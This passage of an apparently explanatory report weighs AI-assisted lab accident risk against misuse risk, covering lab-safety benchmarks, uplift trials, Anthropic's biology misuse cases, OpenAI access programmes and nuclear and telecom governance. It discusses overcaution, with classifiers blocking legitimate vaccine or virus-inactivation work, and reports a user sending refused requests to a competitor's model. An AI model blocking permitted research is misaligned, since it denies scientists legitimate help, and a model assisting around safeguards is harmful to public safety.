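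A newer test, *LABSHIELD* (2026), uses images of a laboratory from several angles to assess models that might operate laboratory equipment themselves. The 32 models tested scored an average of 32.0% lower on open-ended problems in a laboratory setting than on general multiple-choice questions, so a model that can pick the right safety rule from a list may still fail to apply it. The models were particularly weak at interpreting hazards and planning safely.

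Scientists also often adapt published protocols to new experiments, and a mistake in doing so can affect every later step. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The researchers work for Benchling, which sells software to laboratories. Their test measures whether a change makes scientific sense, not whether it is safe. Even so, a laboratory that relied on the weaker models would have many errors to catch.

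All these tests measure knowledge rather than what happens in a laboratory, a weakness that Peppin and colleagues also found in the early misuse studies. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology tests, but saw at most a modest benefit in the laboratory.

Near misses are closer to real accidents and far more common than infections. But GovAI's proposed registry would be a poor measure of whether AI makes laboratories safer, because a rise in recorded near misses may only reflect better reporting.

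The third substitute is to count the mistakes people make during uplift trials, which already produce some of the data. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. People with models asked for materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. At Los Alamos, an early version of the study used a model with vision and voice capabilities, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none.

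Most such errors would waste time without hurting anyone. Misuse trials may not be designed to find the errors that matter for safety. Anthropic defines a critical failure as an error that stops a procedure from working. A protocol that left out the step for killing a virus before a technician handled it might still work but infect the technician, so the omission would not count as a critical failure.

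A model's errors also have opposite implications in the two kinds of study. Anthropic lists a tendency to make "mistakes that require significant expertise to catch" among its reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist. It also found that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry them forward. This is mildly reassuring if the user is a terrorist, but worrying if the user is an honest newcomer in a laboratory without a biosafety officer.

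### Whether an error-rate trial is feasible

A trial comparing how many unsafe mistakes people make with and without AI looks feasible. If people make about one such mistake a week and AI raises the number by a fifth, the formula gives about nine person-years in each group. On Hong and colleagues' schedule, that is roughly 100 people per group; their trial had 76 and 77. The number actually needed would be higher, because a few people may make most of the mistakes, but not thousands of times higher.

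The researchers would agree on a list of unsafe acts, such as opening a container outside a safety cabinet or touching a phone with a contaminated glove. They would use harmless organisms and perhaps a fluorescent dye, which hospital researchers already use to see what staff contaminate when they take off protective clothing. Observers who did not know each person's group could count the unsafe acts from video. The researchers would have to calculate the number of unsafe acts per step attempted as well as per person, because people with AI models got further through the work in Hong and colleagues' trial, which gives them more chances to spill something.

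Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend something close to this. They advise researchers to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, such as using a chemical incorrectly, as well as whether people finish. Their own pilot mainly reported who passed each stage, along with informal observations. Hong and colleagues' main results cover success, speed and progress, but do not compare spills or breaches of safety rules. Neither study was an error-rate trial, though both teams had people working in a laboratory and could have counted their mistakes. Hong and colleagues also kept participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, which someone could still search for unsafe advice.

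An error-rate trial would also have limits. People who know they are being watched take more care, but harmless materials may make them less cautious than they would be with a dangerous virus. Novices make different mistakes from experienced staff, who account for many of the recorded infections. Romero-Severson and colleagues insist that a study's materials stay harmless even if participants make any likely mistake, so a responsible trial could never show directly that a mistake causes an infection. Researchers would have to infer that from accident records.

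A study that assigns a fixed task would also miss one of the main ways AI might cause accidents, which is by encouraging people to attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. To test for this, researchers could let participants choose between an easy project and one that looks hazardous, and see whether those with access to a model chose the hazardous-looking one more often.

### Whether thresholds follow what companies can measure

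There is some direct evidence that companies decide which dangers to track partly by whether they can measure them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a tracked danger to be net new and measurable, where measurable means that the company can build or adopt tests closely related to the severe harm. Misuse of biology meets the measurability requirement fairly easily, since a company can test whether a novice does better with its model. Someone proposing to track accidents would first have to design a test.

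However, the order of events suggests that measurement was not the original reason for the focus on misuse. Anthropic was already worried about weapons when it published its first capability thresholds in 2023, two years before the laboratory trials. At that time it had little more than experts' impressions of what a model could do.

The thresholds are still hard to measure. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower of its two biological thresholds, and it treats its strongest models as if they do. Laboratory trials are also too slow to guide most decisions about releasing a model. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, the companies had newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody could run such a trial for every new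 model. They suggest running a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then using the results to build quicker tests.

Companies could measure the risk of accidents in the same way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a practical virology test on which experts averaged about 22%. A test of laboratory-safety knowledge would be about as easy to run, and Zhou and colleagues published one in 2024. None of the chemical and biological risk tests in the September card measures that knowledge. The difficulty of counting infections can't explain the omission, because companies already test for misuse risk without counting attacks.

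Uplift trials measure capability, which is only part of the risk from misuse. A trial can help estimate a person's chance of getting past certain steps in the chain that Sandberg and Nelson described. It doesn't measure how many people want to attack. Nor can it show how long a real attacker would persist, since its recruits are paid by the hour to grow harmless cells. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that the link between measured uplift and real-world risk depends on factors that remain difficult to quantify. Forecasters such as Righetti have to estimate the missing numbers by judgement to get from a trial to a probability of attack.

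An error-rate trial would be similarly incomplete. It could estimate how often AI leads people into unsafe mistakes, but someone would still have to judge how often such mistakes cause infections and how often infections spread. They could base those judgments on at least some records of real accidents, whereas there are hardly any records of capable people deciding to start a pandemic. If companies accepted the same standard of evidence for accidents that they already accept for misuse, they could begin measuring accidents now.

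## Whether AI developers could reduce laboratory accidents

AI developers have more influence over laboratory practice than they had when they offered only a public chatbot. By 2026, they were vetting the institutions that wanted their most capable biology models, and some had begun to work with automated laboratories. This weakens the simplest version of the tractability argument, which holds that developers cannot prevent unsafe mistakes because they can refuse a request but cannot make a researcher check a glove. Developers would need some way to prevent such mistakes if an error-rate trial found that AI was leading people into them.

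### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which working scientists used its models for worrying biological research. Anthropic states that it does not assert the scientists intended harm, but it lists the cases under biological misuse. It uses "misuse" broadly here, to cover work that could support the development of biological weapons, whether or not the scientist has that aim.

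A classifier blocked the first user's request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research at a military institute. The second user spent weeks planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The third had a model draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The last two worked on venoms and toxins and presented their research mainly as a search for medicines.

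In all five cases, people used the models from places where Anthropic does not offer them. Anthropic gives this as its reason for banning the accounts in the two toxin cases. A breach of regional limits is much easier to establish than an intention to build a weapon. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

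Anthropic says the research in the bird flu case "creates the opportunity for costly lab accidents". The research group probably already had samples of the virus, so refusing to help could not make its laboratory safer. The classifiers did limit the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis and planning. Anthropic's conclusions recommend checks on users, data retention and trusted access, but no measures to make laboratories safer.

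In the toxin cases, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. The same research could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic's main conclusion is that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent from such technical requests, so a classifier cannot allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Even the user may not know what the work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

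Anthropic therefore thinks that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, which adds evidence about the user and their institution. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) similarly argues that current systems cannot reliably tell whether a biological design is dangerous. It recommends checking whether the user is trustworthy, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering.

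Outsiders cannot verify much of Anthropic's account. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Combs quotes a critic on X in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* who dismissed the disclosure as more claims that "cannot be verified". Governments and other AI companies may be able to check some of the findings on the first case, which Anthropic shared with them, but the public has to take Anthropic's word that the projects looked suspicious.

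The physician Céline Gounder (2026) raises a different objection in *Anthropic report*, stressing that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails. She also credits the company with blocking all five concerning chats, but its classifiers let through much of the work in the last three cases.

Others think Anthropic blocks too much. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company, called the safeguards on Fable 5 "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He was not talking only about biology. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether a model could deduce that a scientist has good intentions. If Anthropic is right, a model could not do this from technical questions alone, and honest vaccine researchers will need another way to show that they are legitimate.

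A developer that has to examine institutions anyway could also ask whether they work safely. Safety may even be easier to assess than motives, which nobody can test the way an inspector tests an air filter.

### Certification as a condition of access

GovAI proposes requiring "biosafety certifications or assurances" from users before they get access to AI models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. A certification would normally mean that someone had examined the laboratory, while an assurance might be only a signed promise.

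The proposal's main advantage is that it could cover privately funded laboratories. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists such laboratories among the gaps in American oversight, but an AI developer can impose conditions on any company that wants to use its model.

It is less clear who would issue the certificates. A university's biosafety committee already knows its laboratories, and NIH wants to strengthen these committees. But their members would be judging their colleagues, and a private company may not have a committee. Governments would be more credible. A developer could accept a Canadian laboratory licence as evidence, for example, but the United States has no general equivalent. Developers have no inspectors and would be judging their own customers. Independent auditors are probably the most practical choice, perhaps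 using ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risk in laboratories.

There might not be enough auditors. If 5,000 laboratories applied each year and each inspection took two auditors two days, the work would take 20,000 working days a year, or about 90 full-time auditors. That many would be hard to find among America's few thousand biosafety officers, many of whom already have other duties.

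A fixed fee would be hardest on small laboratories. If certification cost $15,000 (an invented figure), a company with 300 scientists would pay $50 per scientist, while a start-up with three would pay $5,000 per scientist. Developers could pay the fee for small laboratories or exempt users who work only on computers. Anthropic already offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, so a subsidy of this size would not be unusual.

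Developers would also have to decide which users need a certificate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from NTI that bases access on how risky the AI tool is. That makes sense for misuse, but the risk of an accident depends at least as much on the organism. Two laboratories may use the same model, one to work with yeast and the other with anthrax.

Careless laboratories might respond by switching to another developer's model. In Anthropic's first case, requests that its models would refuse went to a competitor's model. To illustrate the possible effect with invented figures, suppose that 20 careless laboratories use a leading model and each has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, for an average of one accident a year among them. Certification leads some to improve, which cuts their chance to 2%. The others switch to a weaker model, whose worse advice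 raises their chance to 6%.

| Laboratories that improve | Laboratories that switch | Average accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.04 |

With these figures, certification helps if more than a quarter of the careless laboratories improve. More would probably improve if every leading developer set the same condition. But the scientists in Anthropic's five cases could not have applied, because the company does not offer its models where they work.

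### What access programmes ask about containment

OpenAI's programmes show that developers are already close to checking laboratory safety. In June 2026 the company released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's main safeguard is choosing customers carefully, and it does not use automated monitors to block the model's answers in real time.

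The selection criteria mostly concern people and accounts. On *Request access*, the application page for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI asks for controls against misuse by insiders, but not for any particular standard of physical containment. Two other OpenAI programmes offer less restricted use of its general models.

| OpenAI programme | What it asks of the institution | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | A service agreement, "biosafety and security controls" and a suitable use | Probably considered under biosafety, but with no published standard |
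| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Ways to report misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person to monitor it | Not listed |
| GPT-Rosalind | Similar controls, strict account security and a person accountable for safety and oversight | Not listed |

The person accountable for safety could be a biosafety officer, but the page does not require one. OpenAI may also ask about containment privately when it reviews an application.

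OpenAI could make containment a condition of Trusted Access for Biology Research without new powers, because the programme's terms already allow it to impose additional requirements on customers at any time. Customers must also tell the company within 24 hours about unauthorised access to the programme or misuse of it. OpenAI could ask for the same notice when someone catches an infection during work that its model helped to plan.

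These programmes would still not reach many of the laboratories that GovAI worries about. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the model is open to organisations with business agreements and to academic laboratories at American universities, so a hobbyist with a garage laboratory is unlikely to qualify.

### Safety advice and warnings

Developers can reach hobbyists through the answers their models give. Those answers could include safety steps for every protocol, questions about the user's equipment, or warnings that a step will produce a mist people could inhale. None of this would require information about the user's intentions.

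Accidents are easier to deal with than misuse in that users have less reason to lie. An attacker has good reason to lie about why they want a protocol, but an honest scientist has little reason to lie about whether their laboratory has a safety cabinet, unless the answer decides whether they get help. Some will exaggerate if it does, so a developer might learn more from a model that asks about equipment in order to give advice than from an application form used to decide who gets help.

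Models can already find some faults in protocols. For one test that OpenAI used, scientists with doctorates recorded 52 protocols from their own work and wrote three questions about each protocol, each describing a mistake and the failed result. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, the general model it is based on. On another test, about serious errors inserted into published protocols, the two scored 36% and 37%, respectively.

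Like Anthropic's count of critical failures, both tests measure whether an experiment works, not whether it could hurt anyone. The scores are also low enough that a laboratory should not assume a protocol is safe just because the model has flagged no problems.

Warnings are also limited because the model has only the information the user gives it, and because people will stop reading warnings that appear in every answer. The benefit might therefore be small. Suppose that half of Canada's laboratories use a model to plan their work, that a third of the accidents in those laboratories involve a step the model helped with, and that good warnings prevent a fifth of those accidents. Warnings would then prevent about 3% of all accidents, or roughly two of the 71 exposure incidents that Canada recorded in 2024. However, a developer could achieve this reduction in every country at once by changing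 one model.

### Self-driving and remotely operated laboratories

A developer has far more control when it, or a company it works with, runs the equipment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The work involved little biological danger, but if it had been dangerous, Ginkgo could have declined to run an experiment and OpenAI could have cut off access to the model. Anthropic has even more direct control over its own biology laboratory, where it is responsible for the staff's gloves and training.

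Engineers have begun to design safety controls for laboratories where AI directs the machines. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes three layers of protection against contamination in automated biology laboratories. If conditions become unsafe, the system stops all activity until someone deals with the problem. It also records each action, which would help the laboratory meet existing rules on tracing biological materials.

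A robot that halts immediately may leave a dish of live bacteria open, so engineers have to work out how to stop it safely at each step and decide who may restart the machines. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) covers both tasks in its account of equipment safety, and warns that automatic limits protect only against hazards that engineers have included in their model of the laboratory. For example, a robot arm could stay within its permitted space and still spread a contaminated sample. Engineers also need to measure how often safety cameras miss hazards.

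GovAI wants containment standards for self-driving laboratories to specify when an experiment should stop for human review. A laboratory might pause, for instance, if a modified virus grew much faster than expected. The pause would have to be automatic, because the machines could carry out several more rounds overnight before anyone looked at the results.

Remote laboratories could make novices safer while putting other people at risk. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that they make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments, and that current biosecurity policy does not address the resulting dual-use concerns. A novice working at a keyboard is less exposed to accidents than one handling a needle, but the operator's technicians still have to clear jams and remove waste from experiments they did not design. Technicians need to know what is in the tubes, and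 the operator needs the authority to refuse work that its building cannot contain.

Few rules make operators do this. Chan and colleagues describe weak controls on closed-loop systems, in which software uses each result to choose the next experiment. Stricter rules for the main remote laboratories could also push some customers elsewhere. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing these laboratories may not be enough if people can send their requests to unregulated equipment.

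### How much of the "no control" claim survives

Developers would still have had little control over the torn glove. A developer whose chatbot helped to plan the influenza experiment could have reminded the researcher to check for tears, but it could not have known whether the researcher did. Developers have even less influence over someone who has downloaded an open model, and none over laboratories that don't use AI. They therefore could not prevent most laboratory accidents.

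The claim is much weaker for vetted institutions. A company that can refuse a laboratory access because of poor account security can also refuse it because of poor containment. The claim is wrong where a developer or its partner runs the equipment.

AI developers train their models to refuse requests that could aid misuse, even though attackers can turn to other models. They could take similarly partial steps against laboratory accidents, such as adding a question about containment to an application form or testing whether their models give safe advice. Both would cost little compared with the classifiers developers already run.

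The "no control" claim was a better explanation in 2023, when Anthropic published its first thresholds and developers mainly offered general chatbots to people they knew little about. It does not explain why OpenAI's 2026 application form for a specialised biology model covers disloyal staff but not containment. OpenAI may have judged that attackers are the greater danger, or assumed that laboratory safety was someone else's responsibility.

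## What nuclear and computer governance show about separating safety from security

Regulators of nuclear power and computing have had to decide how far to separate protection against accidents from protection against attackers. Nuclear regulators wrote many of their rules after accidents and focused much more on terrorists later. AI policy on biology developed in nearly the reverse order. In computing, the European Union requires companies to report serious failures whatever the cause, so there are good figures on how many are caused by attackers.

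### How nuclear power got two sets of rules

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the US regulator tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within six months governments agreed to two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the affected countries, and in 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

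Governments also paid attention to deliberate acts in these years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972, and the convention on protecting nuclear material dates from 1980, 14 years before the convention on nuclear safety. But the 1980 convention was mostly about theft of material in transit between countries, and did little to protect power stations from attack.

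After September 2001 the US regulator ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their security, and in 2005 governments amended the 1980 convention to cover sabotage of nuclear facilities. Yet in the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a group of safety experts still called the security regime "far less developed" than the safety regime.

| | Safety | Security |
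|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, 1980; the 2005 amendment took effect in 2016 |
| What members must do | Regulate civil nuclear power plants to agreed principles | Protect nuclear material and, under the amendment, facilities; prosecute or extradite offenders |
| How others check | Members report every three years and review one another's reports | Members tell the IAEA about their laws, with no regular peer review |
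| Countries outside the treaty | No duty | UN Security Council resolutions 1373 and 1540 bind every UN member |
| IAEA technical guidance | Extensive, and mostly advisory | Sparser in 2010, and mostly advisory |

The nuclear security treaty covers more countries and requires criminal penalties, while the nuclear safety treaty gives governments more opportunity to find out whether their neighbours comply. Neither treaty lets anyone fine a government for running a badly protected plant.

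Resolution 1540 also covers biological weapons, so every country has a binding duty to keep dangerous pathogens away from terrorists. The Security Council has passed no comparable resolution on laboratory leaks.

### Doors that must open and stay shut

At American plants, the reactor, its safety systems and the control room are in a "vital area" behind locked and alarmed doors, according to NEI's industry fact sheet *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*. The locks keep out intruders, but in a fire they could delay firefighters or trap staff. IAEA experts found similar conflicts between safety and security throughout a plant's design. Heavy bunkers make routine maintenance harder, and guards' firing positions may point towards equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Switching off power for maintenance may disable surveillance cameras.

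Many measures serve both safety and security. A nuclear plant's thick containment building holds in radiation and also keeps out attackers. Engineers install backup equipment in case one set fails, but it also forces a saboteur to destroy several targets. Security records of who has entered can also show whether anyone is still inside after an evacuation.

The experts recommended that safety and security specialists work together from the design stage, hold joint emergency exercises and answer to a single manager at each plant. Many countries also see advantages in having a single regulator for both. Where a conflict is unavoidable, the experts would choose the option that minimises the overall risk to the public. They presumed that the acceptable level of risk is the same whether an accident or an attack causes the release.

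That rule is clear but hard to apply, because engineers can estimate how often pipes break much more easily than how often terrorists will attack. Governments therefore usually set a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The plant can then work out how strong its defences should be without estimating how likely an attack is. AI companies' thresholds also avoid this estimate.

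Joint work has grown slowly. The IAEA published its safety and security reports separately before it began a technical series covering both, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. WENRA's *Interfaces between nuclear safety and nuclear security* reports that European regulators created a joint task force in 2017. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) brings together its guidance on how regulators should manage the overlap.

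As in biology, safety staff want to publicise mistakes that security staff would keep secret. The Fukushima disaster shows how much this can matter. After 2001 the US regulator required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, such as those from an aircraft attack, including with portable pumps. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the accident might have been preventable if the Japanese regulator had passed on the American security measures and the plant's operator had adopted them. The details of those measures were sensitive, which cannot have helped them to spread.

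### Sagan's warning about adding guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards, the most obvious response to the attacks of 2001, could make nuclear sites less secure. Extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways a backup can backfire.

The first is common-mode error, in which one failure disables everything at once. Sagan's example is aircraft engines. An extra engine helps if the others stop, but it could also explode and destroy them. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing, an invented and unrealistically high figure, and that 40% of failures destroy the other engines, which is Sagan's assumption. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. An extra guard could do similar damage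 by secretly working for the attackers.

The second is shirking, which can happen with guards but not with backup pumps. Each guard may relax because someone else is watching. The third is overcompensation, when people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan argues that this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Managers approved a launch in very cold weather partly because a joint in the booster rocket had a second seal, but the cold affected both seals.

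Safety equipment can also cause an accident directly. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but questioned how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each new guard lowers it by 15% of its current level, the force never becomes useless. More guards might make each one more effective, because some guards had said they would run from an attack they could not win. Bunn also reported signs that plants had overworked their guards and hastily hired new ones after 2001, which supports Sagan's concern but for different reasons.

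Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. In a talk recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to check whether a security measure creates new hazards, but it does not show that adding guards usually does.

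American biodefence offers a closer parallel to AI and biology. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government paid for many new high-containment laboratories to study possible weapons and develop treatments. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office warned that adding laboratories increased the total national risk. The expansion gave more people the same kind of access to dangerous pathogens as Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect for the letters. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years sent live anthrax, which it believed it had killed, to dozens of laboratories, mostly for work on defences against attack. Nobody fell ill, but a security programme had made the accident possible.

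### What causes computer outages

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collects reports of the most serious failures in telephone and internet services. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 of them. It uses "security incident" for a failure of any origin, such as a digger cutting a cable, and measures the damage by multiplying the number of users affected by the hours each failure lasted.

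| Cause | Share of incidents, 2024 | User hours lost (millions) | Average per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 60% | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human error | 19% | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 13% | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious action | 8% | 184 | 12.3 |

Malicious action caused 6% of the 1,930 incidents reported between 2012 and 2024. The average malicious incident did about two and a half times as much damage as the average system failure, but malicious action caused only about a tenth of all lost hours. Arson caused about half of the hours lost to malicious action, and cut or stolen cables caused most of the rest, so most of those hours were not lost to hacking.

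Financial companies also report more system failures than cybersecurity incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 serious computer incidents at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Companies classed 51% as system failures and 10% as cybersecurity incidents, and could choose more than one category.

Counts of lost user hours miss a spy who reads messages for a year without interrupting the service. The European Supervisory Authorities also suggest that cybersecurity incidents are few because defences work. If so, the 10% reflects the harm that gets past those defences and is a poor guide to how much attackers would do without them. Defences could also explain why biological attacks are rare, but there is less evidence for this because far fewer people are known to have tried one.

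Defences can also cause failures. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent an update to its software that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update needed 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have accessed. Because the software runs in the innermost part of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

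Security companies send updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A company worried mainly about mistakes would send an update to a few computers first and wait. CrowdStrike adopted more gradual releases after the failure, which fits Sagan's common-mode error because millions of separate computers depended on the same protection. It was also an extreme case of a common problem. Naydenov and colleagues found that telecom users lost more than 500 million hours to faulty software changes and updates in 2024, more than to any other technical cause.

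### Rules that cover every cause

The EU has two main laws on reporting computer failures. NIS2, a directive that countries had to apply from October 2024, covers important services such as energy, transport, health and telecoms. DORA, a regulation that took effect in January 2025, covers finance. Under both laws, whether a company must report a failure depends mainly on the failure's effects.

Under NIS2 a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and usually a final report within a month after that. The early warning has to mention any suspicion of a malicious act, but the company must report the incident whether or not it suspects one. Companies must also prepare for "all hazards" and may report near misses.

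DORA requires financial companies to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. In the final report, they choose from five types of root cause: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. Investigators often don't know the cause of a failure in its first hours, so a law that applied only to attacks would miss some attacks as well as all accidents.

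Cause-neutral rules can still produce poor data. The European Supervisory Authorities found that companies and countries still reported in different ways, and that some companies had entered dates where the form asked for sums of money. About 15% of the incidents companies notified in 2025 had no final report by the cutoff date.

British guidance covers the stage before anything fails. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, published by NPSA, the government's protective security authority, is written mainly for railway safety engineers. "Security-informed safety" means considering attackers when managing safety risks, because tampering with a signal could cause the same crash as a fault in it. Under the code, a company should record every conflict it identifies between safety and security, what it decided and why. The *Code of Practice* from the IET, a British engineering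 institution, says this is necessary because safety and security teams often work in different parts of a company, and their work may come together only under managers too senior to follow the technical detail.

Railways already had strong safety departments, so the code adds security to their work. An AI company would need to add accident prevention instead, since its biology staff already study attackers. It could start by recording conflicts between safety and security like those the rail code describes. For example, if a classifier blocked a question about inactivating a virus safely, the company would write down why it had put the risk of misuse ahead of the risk of an accident.

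### Where the comparisons fail

The world has a little over 400 working nuclear power reactors, all of them large, expensive and licensed. Canada alone has more than twice as many active licences for work with pathogens and toxins, and some countries do not license such laboratories. A nuclear operator controls the doors, the guards and the reactor, so a single manager can settle a conflict between safety and security. With AI and biology, one company usually controls the model and another controls the laboratory. The IAEA's advice on unified management therefore suits an AI company that runs its own laboratory much better than one that sells access to a chatbot.

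Computer failures are frequent enough to count, and most end when somebody repairs the system. Radioactive material can spread across a continent, as it did from Chernobyl, but unlike a pathogen it does not multiply. Because pathogens multiply, one biological event could do more harm than all the others combined, so the 8% attributed to attackers in the telecom figures can't be used as their share of biological risk.

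The reporting rules carry over better, because they don't require anyone to know which danger is greater. A government could require AI developers and laboratories to report any serious biological incident in which a model played a part, and include a question about intent on the form. The EU's Code of Practice for AI already does this for deaths and serious harm to health. GovAI's proposed registry of accidents and near misses would need the same kind of form. Because serious biological incidents are rare, it would take many years of reports to produce percentages like those for telecom.

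Neither field provides evidence that focusing on attackers has led to deaths by drawing attention away from accidents. Nuclear security was added to a mature safety system, and a security measure might have helped at Fukushima. The CrowdStrike failure disrupted hospitals, but nobody seems to have publicly traced a death to it. A faulty security product caused the failure, which is a different problem from neglecting accidents.

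Aviation provides a clearer case of a security measure contributing to deaths. After 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. The designers assumed that the danger would come from the passenger cabin. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door was not the only cause, and similar doors may have prevented hijackings that would have killed more people.
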